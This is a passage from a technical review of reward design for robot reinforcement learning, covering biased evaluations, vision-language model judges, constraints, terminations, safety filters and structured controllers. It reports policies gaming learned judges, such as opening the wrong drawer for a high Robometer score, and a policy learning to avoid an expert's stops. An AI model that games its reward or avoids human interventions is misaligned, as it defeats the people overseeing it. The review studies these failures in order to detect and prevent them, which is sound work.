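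If every robot is pushed at the same point in its step cycle, testing more robots makes the measured fall rate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. Pushing each robot at a random moment within a window at least one step cycle long fixes this. Bora used a one-second window, and the fall rates then increased with the size of the push.

| Size of push | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
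| Falls while walking (%) | 3 | 27 | 35 | 47 |
| Falls while standing (%) | 10 | 38 | 44 | 62 |

A large difference between pushes from the left and from the right also disappeared.

Bora's summary of the results hid a further weakness. The evaluation program reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. An engineer could easily take this to mean that the robot survives that push from every direction, but 38 percent of the robots fell in another direction. To support a claim about every direction, the program would have to report the result from the worst one.

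All these cases come from one policy, which Bora trained in stages in simulation from a single random seed, so they don't show how common such errors are. But the dilution bound is simple arithmetic that engineers can apply to their own gates before training, and the timing error can affect any test that starts periodic gaits together.

### Vision-language models as judges

A training run has thousands of episodes, too many for people to watch, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take both images and text, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an openly available model of this kind, which takes the instruction, ten video frames and the final view from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success.

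On 268 new episodes from a type of robot that appeared in its training data, RoboJev had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2 percent. On 459 episodes from other laboratories and robots, it scored 78.2 percent, slightly below the 79.4 percent of the model Chen started from, which lacked the extra training on robots. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on these episodes, with the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate rising from about 3 to about 15 percentage points. Chen had inspected the test sets while developing the model, so even these results may somewhat overstate its performance.

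Sometimes the video doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. A person who labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets found the outcome ambiguous in 65 of them. An engineer who uses a judge that relies on video should let it abstain, or add another camera.

Other mistakes are obvious to a human viewer. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an episode that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel rather than clearly placed on it. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

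The wording of the instruction can also change whether a model scores a recording as a success. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and paired each with about nine paraphrases of its instruction. They counted how often a model scored the same recording as a failure under one paraphrase and a success under another. When the paraphrases changed a description of the action into a description of the goal, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 contradicted itself on 30 percent of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 percent. A small model trained specifically to score robots did so on 9 percent.

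These figures count a recording if even one of about nine paraphrases produces a contradiction, so they overstate how often a single rewording changes the verdict. With GPT-5.1, about 10 percent of individual paraphrases got a different verdict from the original instruction. The general models in the test are also older than the GPT-6 models that Chen used. Still, an engineer can score each episode under several wordings with little extra computation and send episodes with conflicting verdicts to a person.

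### Judges as training rewards

A judge that is good enough for testing may not be good enough for training. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour. When an engineer uses a judge to rank finished policies, occasional errors tend to average out. When the judge supplies the reward, training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and a single kind of failure that the judge scores as success may be enough to ruin the result. They searched the literature up to July 2026 and found that robotics researchers had barely measured how far a policy can exploit a learned judge.

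*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking in a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The study trained an existing policy further with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, and checked the results against the simulator's record of the drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the reward was the simulator's own measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

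The usual check on a judge would have missed this. A random success outscored a random failure 85 percent of the time, which looks good. But a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17 percent of all failures, and successes outscored the rest about 91 percent of the time, so the average hid the problem:

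$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Luo and colleagues explain the growth in wrong-drawer failures with a simple model of training. Let training make each trajectory $\tau$ more or less probable according to its reward $r(\tau)$, with strength $\eta$:

$$\pi_\eta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\eta\, r(\tau)}$$

Here $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory before training. For an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, differentiating the logarithm of its probability $p_\eta(c)$ at $\eta = 0$ gives

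$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log p_\eta(c)\Big|_{\eta=0} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Early in training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all episodes. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with successes and wrong-drawer failures.

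This case also shows a limit of the diagnostic test. A policy that always opened the middle drawer would score about 0.64, above the trained policy's average of about 0.46, so the test would indicate a search failure. That is correct in that a better policy exists under this reward. But the reward hardly distinguishes the two drawers, so an engineer who only improved the search might wait a long time for the wrong-drawer failures to disappear. In a second study, with a different drawer layout and starting policy, wrong-drawer failures scored higher on average than successes (0.70 versus 0.63), which is a specification error. The engineer should therefore score each common kind of failure separately.

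The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward, with 120 trials in each row of the table.

| Training reward | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on re-rendered video | 18.3 | 10.8 |

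The last row shows their repair. After each simulated episode, the program puts every object that the instruction does not mention back where it started, renders the video again and has Robometer score the new version. Opening the wrong drawer then earns little reward, because the new video shows that drawer unmoved. Rendering the video again without moving anything back did not help. Giving zero reward whenever another drawer moved did not help either, because successful robots often nudged the other drawers too. The repair needs a simulator that can reset objects. Such a simulator can often measure task completion directly, so the repair is most useful when completion is hard to define in code.

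The engineer can apply the same reasoning before training by running the starting policy, labeling each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring all of them with the judge. If wrong-object failures score above the episodes they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. This check takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

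The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task, they tried three arrangements of the blocks and predicted trouble in one. Stacking the wrong block rose from 20 to 69 percent of episodes in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and the check works only for a kind of failure that somebody has already named.

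Wan and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require naming the failure. The engineer scores the first and last policies of a training run with the judge used in training, and again with a panel of judges that played no part in it. If $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ are the two improvements, the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{train}}}$$

is near 1 when the panel confirms the gain and near 0 when it does not. A negative ratio means that the policy got worse in the panel's view while the training score rose. The ratio is unreliable when the training gain is small, so Wan and colleagues advise reporting both differences.

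A panel of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues also trained policies against a separate reward model, RoboReward-8B, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points. RoboReward-8B gave wrong-drawer failures and successes the same average score, 0.95, on the starting policy's episodes, so adding it to a panel would not have exposed Robometer's error.

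## Constraints, terminations and safety filters

An engineer who can name a failure, such as opening the wrong drawer, can forbid it by limiting a measured quantity, ending the episode when the robot breaks a rule, or correcting the controller's commands before they reach the motors. A prohibition is the weakest kind of built-in knowledge, because it rules out some behaviour and leaves the learner to work out how to do the task.

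### Limits in place of weights

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer defines one or more costs alongside the reward. A cost might be the energy used at each step, or 1 whenever a joint exceeds its torque limit. If $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of cost $i$ under policy $\pi$, and $b_i$ is its limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

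*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes Lagrangian relaxation as a widely applied way to solve it. The method gives each cost a penalty weight $\lambda_i$ and trains the policy on

$$J(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\big(J_{C_i}(\pi) - b_i\big)$$

In its standard form, it then adjusts each weight after a round of training, with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_{C_i}(\pi) - b_i)\big)$$

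The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare.

Suppose a robot's reward is its speed $v$, its energy use is $v^2$ and the limit on energy is 1. For a given weight $\lambda$ on the energy constraint, the best speed is $1/(2\lambda)$. At a weight of 0.2, the robot runs at 2.5 metres per second and uses 6.25 units of energy, which is 5.25 over the limit. With a step size of 0.02, the weight then rises to 0.305 and the robot slows to 1.64 metres per second. The weight eventually settles at 0.5 and the speed at 1 metre per second.

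A designer could have obtained the same policy by setting the weight to 0.5 by hand. But if the designer then doubled the reward for speed, the fixed weight would let the robot run at 2 metres per second and use four times the permitted energy. The Lagrangian method would raise the weight to 1 and keep the robot at the energy limit. With this method, the designer chooses the limit, which is a physical quantity, and the algorithm calculates the weight.

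The adjustment can be unstable. With a step size of 0.2, the first update raises the weight from 0.2 to 1.25, and the robot slows to 0.4 metres per second before the weight comes down. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) cites this sensitivity to settings as a reason to look for another method.

Limits of this kind also leave most of the hacking problem unsolved. If one policy meets every limit with room to spare, all slightly different policies meet them too, so the impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues still applies, as it does to a robot with a locked joint. A limit on an average also permits brief, violent violations as long as the robot is gentle the rest of the time.

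### Constraints that cut off future reward

Ending an episode is an older and simpler way to enforce a rule. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded motions, ended an episode when the torso or head touched the ground and gave no reward for the remaining time. This discouraged falling and kept the training data from consisting largely of characters struggling on the floor.

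A legged robot may have dozens of rules, however, and an untrained policy breaks some of them at almost every step. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore made the termination a matter of degree. If $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, the probability of termination is

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violation, and $p_i^{\max}$ sets how strict the rule is. The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, but the algorithm scales the present and future rewards used for learning by $1-\delta$. For hard rules, such as those against hitting the ground with a knee, $p_i^{\max}$ is 1. For the others, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the policy can explore before it learns to comply.

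The value of a state, meaning the return the policy expects from there, becomes

$$V(s_t) = (1-\delta_t)\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

A violation therefore reduces the robot's expected return by the fraction $\delta_t$. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a healthy robot has an expected return of 100, and a termination probability of 10 percent reduces it by 10. A robot that will fall in five steps whatever it does has an expected return of only 4.9, so the same violation reduces it by about 0.5. The penalty is smallest when the expected return is low, which may be just before a fall.

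On flat ground in simulation, policies trained with CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a more complicated constrained method. When Chane-Sane and colleagues ended the episode at every violation, the robot learned nothing.

They then tested the policies on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motor torque should not exceed 3 newton-metres. External cameras tracked the robot so that it could look up the shape of the surrounding terrain. The table gives the percentage of 40 attempts in which the robot crossed each obstacle. In the first row, the reward is for following the commanded speed, while in the second the speed command is itself a constraint.

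| Training | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100 | 42.5 | 97.5 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 0.5 |
| Speed as a constraint | 97.5 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 90.6 | 1.7 |
| Style rules on all terrain | 50 | 40 | 30 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 3.7 |

The policy in the first row complied best with the torque limit, but it often stood still instead of climbing the stairs sideways. Standing still is an easy way to avoid violating a constraint. Making the speed command a constraint too made this behavior much less common, but it increased torque violations.

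The last row shows the drawback of a rule that applies too widely. The style rules keep the body level and the hips within a narrow range, which suits flat ground, but the robot has to tilt to climb a platform as high as its own body. In the other two versions, the style rules switched off wherever the terrain was uneven.

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, applied CaT to Bolt, a two-legged robot with no arms and feet that each touch the ground at a single point. They used a constraint to choose the gait. Requiring exactly one foot on the ground produced walking, and retraining with a requirement of either both feet or neither produced jumping. They pushed the real robot more than 300 times to find the largest shove it could withstand from each direction. It also recovered after they pulled a carpet from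 under it, and made over 50 jumps in a row.

The average force on each foot stayed at about 90 percent of the robot's weight, which Roux and colleagues take as evidence that the limit on contact force held outside the simulator. But when the simulator lacked an accurate model of joint friction, the real robot collapsed as soon as they switched the policy on.

### When ending the episode pays

CaT assumes that rewards are never negative. If the bracketed term in the value equation is negative, violating a constraint scales it toward zero and so raises the return. Ordinary terminations have the same weakness.

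Suppose a walking robot must reach a door 200 steps away. It loses 1 unit of reward per step for energy use and receives 50 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. A fall ends the episode, and the robot can fall within 10 steps by throwing itself to the floor. The first column of figures shows the result. The second adds a common remedy, a bonus of 2 for every step the robot stays up, which makes the net reward 1 per step. The third is explained below.

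| Behaviour | Return at −1 per step | Return at +1 per step | Return at −1 per step, fall counted as an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 10 | −9.6 | 9.6 | −100 |
| Reaches the door at step 200 | −79.9 | 93.3 | −79.9 |
| Stays upright and never arrives | −100 | 100 | −100 |

Both the original reward and the version with a bonus for staying up are misspecified. Under the original reward, falling at once is the best of the three behaviours, and the reward for arriving would have to exceed about 575 for the walk to score higher. The bonus prevents the falling but makes loitering the best behaviour, because arrival also ends the episode and stops the bonus.

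Experiments have produced both kinds of failure. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a pendulum penalized at each step learned to trigger the termination condition. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared rewards of different signs for agents learning from demonstrations. With positive rewards, the agents failed in every environment and ran until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end the episode, but led to shorter episodes and fewer successes when there were other ways to end it.

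The same bias can be mistaken for learning. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for it with two versions of a three-state task, one where every reward is +1 and one where every reward is −1. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well in the negative version without learning anything about the task, so only the positive version reveals the bias.

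In the example above, a penalty of about 78 for falling would also make the walk worthwhile, but the designer would again be setting a weight by hand. The table's third column shows another fix, in which the learner treats the fall as an interruption of the data and adds its estimate of the return the robot would have received if it had stayed on the floor. At −1 per step forever, that return is −100 from the moment of the fall, so falling is no longer the better choice. The estimate may be poor because each episode ends at the fall, so the robot never experiences lying on the floor.

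*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses this repair for policies that a human expert supervises and can stop. When a stop counted as a true ending, it cut off all other rewards, so the policy learned to avoid stops even though the experimenters had set the reward for doing so to zero. This incentive outweighed the terms that should have kept the policy close to its earlier, competent behaviour, and its success at the task collapsed.

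### The humanoid that walked without its feet

A termination rule can also define part of the task without the designer noticing. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from 2024 work by Batra and colleagues, in which a standard simulated humanoid must move forward as fast as possible. The benchmark has the usual torso-height termination rule, which saves computation and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the value of the good steps before it.

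Batra and colleagues removed the height rule to see what else their algorithm would find. The algorithm looks for many different gaits, rewards behaviour it has not produced before, and sorts the gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The researchers had assumed that a share of 0 was impossible. Without the rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and used its hips to push itself along, with its torso and hands in the air. Each foot almost never touched the ground.

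The gait satisfies the written task, since the robot moves forward. Only the termination rule required it to walk upright. That rule had excluded a whole family of working gaits, including one that its users had thought impossible. The case doesn't show that sliding on the hips would have beaten walking under the usual reward, because this search sought variety as well as speed. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar result in which a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

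Designers sometimes use termination rules deliberately in this way. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to ride a four-wheeled transport board without examples of skateboarding. An episode ended if the foot on the board slid more than 5 centimetres, if both feet stood on the board, if the robot twisted too far from the board's direction, or if it broke any of five other task-specific rules. In all three training runs, the robot learned to keep one foot on the board and push with the other, and it held this stance about 98 percent of the time. The team saw none of the exploits they had identified earlier.

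However, the pushing foot barely left the ground, and the movement was closer to a shuffle than a stride. No rule forbade this, and one reward term favoured a low foot. The episode also ended when the board went out of bounds, so moving forward, which the task rewards, could also cut off future reward. The slowest of the three policies had the longest episodes and the highest total reward. The study did not test the rules one at a time, so it can't show which of them mattered. The policies also started from one that could already walk.

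### Filtering the commands

Terminations teach a policy to avoid violations, but a trained policy may still commit one. A safety filter checks each command as the robot runs and changes it if necessary. The most common design uses a *control barrier function*, a function $h(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. If $u$ is the command and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, the filter requires

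$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, give the filter as a small optimisation that finds the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed:

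$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Consider a cart that rolls towards a wall, with its speed $v$ as the command. Let $h$ be the distance $d$ to the wall. Then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,d$$

If a policy always commands 1.5 metres per second and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall. From there the filter replaces the command with $v = d$, and the distance shrinks as $1.5\,e^{-t}$, so in this model the cart never reaches the wall. Three seconds later, it is 7 centimetres away and moving at 7 centimetres per second.

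A real cart can't change speed instantly. If its brakes can slow it by at most $a_b$, a safe state must leave room to stop, so the engineer uses

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_b}$$

For a cart moving towards the wall, the condition on its acceleration $a$ is then

$$a \le a_b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the engineer assumes the brakes can slow the cart at up to 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second and 1.5 metres from the wall, $h$ is 0.5, and the filter requires braking of at least 1.5. If the floor is slippery and the true maximum is 1, the cart needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall at 1 metre per second, even though the filter's calculation was correct for the assumed brakes.

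The guarantee therefore assumes that the dynamics are known, that the sensors measure the true state, that some available command always meets the condition and that the controller updates often enough. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues show that if the modelled dynamics are slightly wrong, the system still stays within a larger set, which grows with the error. If the simple cart can roll up to 0.1 metres per second faster than its command, that set extends 10 centimetres beyond the surface of the wall, so the guarantee no longer rules out a collision.

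An engineer who knows a bound on the error can subtract it from the left side of the condition, which keeps the cart on the safe side of the wall. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) builds such a margin into a filter for discrete-time controllers. Too large a margin restricts the robot more than safety requires, so Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues instead estimated the error from data recorded on each run. Their biped had to walk on stepping stones, and a large margin could have left it nowhere to step.

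*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test of a safety filter whose learned components assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. The experimenters lowered the real coefficient without giving the controller the new value, and ran it at 4 metres per second through 16 layouts it had not trained on.

| Friction coefficient | Unsafe layouts, planner alone | Unsafe layouts, with filter | Goals reached, planner alone | Goals reached, with filter |
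|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter failed once at the lower friction but still helped a great deal, although with only 16 layouts the difference in safety fell just short of statistical significance. When the filter found no command that met its condition, it could relax the condition slightly. It did this on 0.16 percent of steps at the correct friction but on 1 percent or more at the wrong ones, so an engineer could log how often it happens as a warning that the model no longer fits. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) found a similar benefit in simulation. Without a filter, a humanoid stepping sideways pushed one foot more than 3 centimetres into the other, while a filter designed to tolerate model error kept the feet apart.

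A filter can also hide a bad policy. The cart's policy keeps commanding 1.5 metres per second right up to the wall, and because the reward depends on the cart's actual motion, training does not push the command lower. If the filter is removed, the cart crashes. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) address this in *CBF-RL* by filtering commands during training and adding a reward term that discourages commands the filter would have to correct. They report that a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Without the filter, though, safety again depends on what the policy has learned.

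A filter has no effect on reward hacking inside the safe set. If the proxy rewards speed in either direction, the cart can move back and forth a metre from the wall indefinitely without triggering a correction.

### Whether prohibitions are easier to write

Laidlaw and colleagues accept that constraints can prevent the misbehaviour that a flawed reward produces, but they object that constrained learning merely moves the difficulty from designing the reward to choosing "a set of constraints and weights". That set can be large. Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 constraint terms for their robot, each with a threshold someone had to choose.

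Many prohibitions are easier to state than a preference. Chane-Sane and colleagues argue that limits on torque and joint speed have clear physical meanings, so nobody should have to find them by trial and error. An engineer can find the torque that damages a motor without knowing anything about the rest of the reward, but to set a penalty weight for torque, they have to know how much every other term contributes to the reward and revise the weight whenever one of those terms changes.

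This reply works for constraints that prevent motor damage, but much less well for constraints on style. "Keep the body level" expresses a preference about how walking should look, although it resembles a prohibition, and it was wrong once the robot reached a platform. Chane-Sane and colleagues had to add a test for flat ground so that the rule applied only there.

Prohibitions also differ in how much foresight they need. The rule against standing on the skateboard with both feet blocks one exploit that somebody had anticipated. The torso-height rule forbids a whole region of states, and it excluded the hip-sliding gait years before anyone knew of the gait. A broad rule gives some protection against behaviour nobody has imagined, but it would also stop a robot from crawling when there was good reason to.

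## Building structure into the controller's actions

Instead of forbidding behaviour, a designer can settle part of the movement in advance and leave the policy to choose the rest. Let $z$ be the policy's output and $u$ the command that reaches the motors. The designer supplies a fixed function $g$ that turns one into the other, often using the current state $s$:

$$u = g(s, z)$$

How well this protects against reward hacking depends on which commands $g$ can produce. If the policy can still obtain any command in any state by choosing a suitable $z$, every degenerate solution remains possible, and the structure only changes how easily the learner finds each behaviour. If $g$ can't produce some commands, the policy can't carry out behaviours that need them, whatever the optimiser or reward.

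### Locked and coupled joints

The simplest structure takes a choice away. A locked joint has a constant target, and coupled joints share one output of the policy:

$$q_1^* = c, \qquad q_2^* = q_3^* = z_1$$

Here $q_j^*$ is the target angle of joint $j$ and $c$ is a constant. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) uses both on a simulated robot arm. A single output opens and closes the gripper's two fingers symmetrically. In the pushing tasks the gripper is locked, so that output does nothing and the arm can't pick up the block and carry it. This doesn't matter when the target is on the table, but in the paper's pick-and-place task about half of the targets are in the air, and the arm couldn't bring the block to them with the gripper locked.

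### Feedback loops under the policy

Policies for legged robots seldom command motor torques directly. They usually output target angles, and a fast feedback loop drives each joint towards its target:

$$\tau = k_p(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q, \qquad q^* = q_0 + c\,a$$

The torque $\tau$ grows with the distance between the target $q^*$ and the actual angle $q$, and the second term damps the motion. The target is a standing pose $q_0$ plus the policy's output $a$ scaled by a constant $c$, which is 0.5 on Bora's humanoid. An output of zero therefore targets the standing pose, and an untrained policy moves randomly around it.

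Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*, explain why such a loop makes learning easier. Their running example is a system with one state variable:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, the system is unstable. At $a = 1.1$, a small change in one command has grown about 117-fold after 50 steps, so the return depends extremely sensitively on early commands. Suppose the policy instead chooses a target $\bar x_t$ and a feedback loop computes the command:

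$$u_t = k(\bar x_t - x_t)$$

The state now carries over from one step to the next with a factor of $a - bk$. With $b = 1$ and $k = 0.3$, that factor is 0.8, so the effect of a small change has practically vanished after 50 steps.

Their theorem covers nonlinear systems. Let $\alpha$ be the factor by which a disturbance grows per step and $T$ the length of the episode. Their bound on the curvature of the return with respect to the policy's parameters grows as $T^4\alpha^{3T}$ when $\alpha$ is above 1 but only as $T$ when it is below 1. High curvature forces a gradient method to take tiny steps. The bounds on the error and variance of their gradient estimates improve similarly when $\alpha$ is below 1.

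They combined this loop with gradients from a rough model and trained on real machines. A small racing car learned to follow a figure of eight more accurately from 2.2 minutes of driving, although the model left out drag and motor delays. A four-legged robot needed 5.9 minutes, using a model that included only its position and heading.

The feedback loop doesn't change the reward, and it doesn't exclude any behaviour if the targets are unlimited, because a policy can produce any command $u$ in state $x$ by setting the target to $x + u/k$. We should therefore expect feedback loops to fix search failures but not specification errors. They also need a stabilising controller, and Westenbroek and colleagues note that there may be no known way to design one for tasks with a lot of contact, such as handling objects.

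### Rhythmic generators

Walking and swimming are repetitive motions, so a designer can supply the rhythm and let the policy adjust it. *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (2019) introduced an architecture in which the policy adjusts the parameters of a rhythmic motion generator at every time step. With the rhythm supplied, even a linear policy was enough to make a four-legged robot walk.

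Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2022), in *CPG-RL*, gave each leg of a four-legged robot an oscillator modelled on the neural circuits in the spinal cord that produce rhythmic movement. For leg $i$, with phase $\theta_i$ and amplitude $r_i$, the equations are

$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i, \qquad \ddot r_i = \kappa\left(\frac{\kappa}{4}(\mu_i - r_i) - \dot r_i\right)$$

The policy sets the frequency $\omega_i$, up to 4.5 cycles per second, and the amplitude $\mu_i$ that $r_i$ settles towards, while $\kappa$ is a constant. A third output, omitted here, turns the direction of the step. For a step straight ahead, the foot's target position is

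$$x_i = -d\,(r_i - 1)\cos\theta_i, \qquad z_i = -h + g_c\sin\theta_i \ \text{ while the foot is in the air}$$

where $d$ is the longest step, $h$ the height of the body and $g_c$ the height to which the foot lifts. The designer chooses $g_c$ directly, so the reward needs no term for lifting the feet. It has only six terms, for following the commanded motion, keeping the body steady and saving energy. The real robot walked with a load of 13.75 kilograms, 115 percent of its own nominal mass, which it had not carried in training.

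On level ground, the generator prevents the robot from dragging a foot during the air phase of a step. A policy can still keep the robot in place, either by setting the frequency to zero so that it stands or by setting $\mu_i$ to 1 so that it marches on the spot. The speed terms of the reward have to discourage both.

A generator can also keep the policy away from errors in the simulator. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a soft robotic fish whose single motor bends its tail. Their fast simulator computes thrust from the tail's speed at that moment and ignores the swirling wake that a real tail leaves. For a stroke of amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, it gives

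$$v = 2\pi f A, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2$$

A stroke of 30 degrees once a second and a flutter of 3 degrees ten times a second have the same peak speed, so the simulator gives them the same thrust. A policy with direct control of the motor learned to flutter. Limiting the motor's speed didn't stop this, because the policy could reduce the amplitude and raise the frequency. Smoothing the commands with a low-pass filter also failed, because the policy moved to still higher frequencies.

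Maloney and colleagues then let the policy set only the six parameters of a generator:

$$\theta_m = \theta_c + a_1\cos\phi + b_1\sin\phi + a_2\cos 2\phi + b_2\sin 2\phi, \qquad \dot\phi = \omega$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the motor's target angle. They capped the frequency $\omega$ to match the range of strokes they had used to fit the simulator's fluid coefficients. If the cap were 2 cycles per second, for example, a simple stroke would need an amplitude of at least 15 degrees to reach the speed of the flutter above.

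The policy ran on the real fish in an outdoor pool without further tuning. It came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 attempts with a static target and in 5 of 8 with disturbances, which shows that the generator's gait transfers reasonably well. The argument that the flutter would not have transferred is weaker, and Maloney and colleagues present it only as a qualified expectation. They trained the policy with a nearly ideal motor, but the real one is heavy and slow, so a realistic motor model might also have restrained the flutter.

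### Corrections to a fixed controller

In *residual control*, the designer supplies a complete controller $\pi_H$ and the policy learns a correction $f_\theta$:

$$u = \pi_H(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

The fixed part can be very simple. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), the fixed controller moves the hand towards its goal $x^*$ in proportion to the remaining distance, $\pi_H = -k_p(x - x^*)$.

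*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on a real arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them. The reward penalised the distance to the goal and any tilt or displacement of the standing blocks. When the standing blocks started straight, the hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 trials. When they started at random angles of up to 20 degrees, it succeeded in 2 of 20, compared with 15 of 20 when a learned correction was added. The robot learned this correction, small nudges that straightened the blocks, in about three hours of practice.

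Silver and colleagues show the benefit for search more clearly. Their simulated arm had to push a slippery block to a target and received a reward only when the block was there. The fixed controller was designed for higher friction and pushed the block off the table. After a million steps of training a correction to this controller, the arm succeeded. A policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps never touched the block. This must be a search failure, because a policy that never touches the block earns no reward unless the block happens to start at the target.

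The initial size of the correction matters. Silver and colleagues initialise the network's last layer to zero, so training starts from the fixed controller's exact behaviour. They also train the estimate of future return for a while before changing the policy, since a poor estimate could spoil a good controller. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) reports that starting with little random variation helped greatly, because it kept the combined controller close to the fixed one early in training.

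An unlimited correction rules nothing out. To obtain any other policy $\pi'$, the learner only has to find $f_\theta = \pi' - \pi_H$. Silver and colleagues describe the learner's problem as an ordinary one with the same reward function $R$ and altered transition probabilities:

$$T^{(\pi_H)}(s, a, s') = T\big(s,\ \pi_H(s) + a,\ s'\big)$$

When the reward depends only on the state, learning a correction to a fixed controller leaves the return of each behaviour unchanged. But a penalty on effort changes the objective if it applies to the correction instead of the total command, because staying close to the fixed controller then reduces the penalty.

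Johannink and colleagues demonstrated this freedom by adding a constant error to the commands, which the learned part cancelled. This makes the method robust to a bad controller, but the learner could also cancel a good one if the reward favoured something else.

A limit on the size of the correction gives real protection. *Res-HIL* (2026) credits an earlier method, Policy Decorator, with using bounded corrections to refine large policies learned from demonstrations. To see what a bound guarantees, suppose a hand moves at a speed equal to the proportional controller's command plus a correction of at most $\epsilon$:

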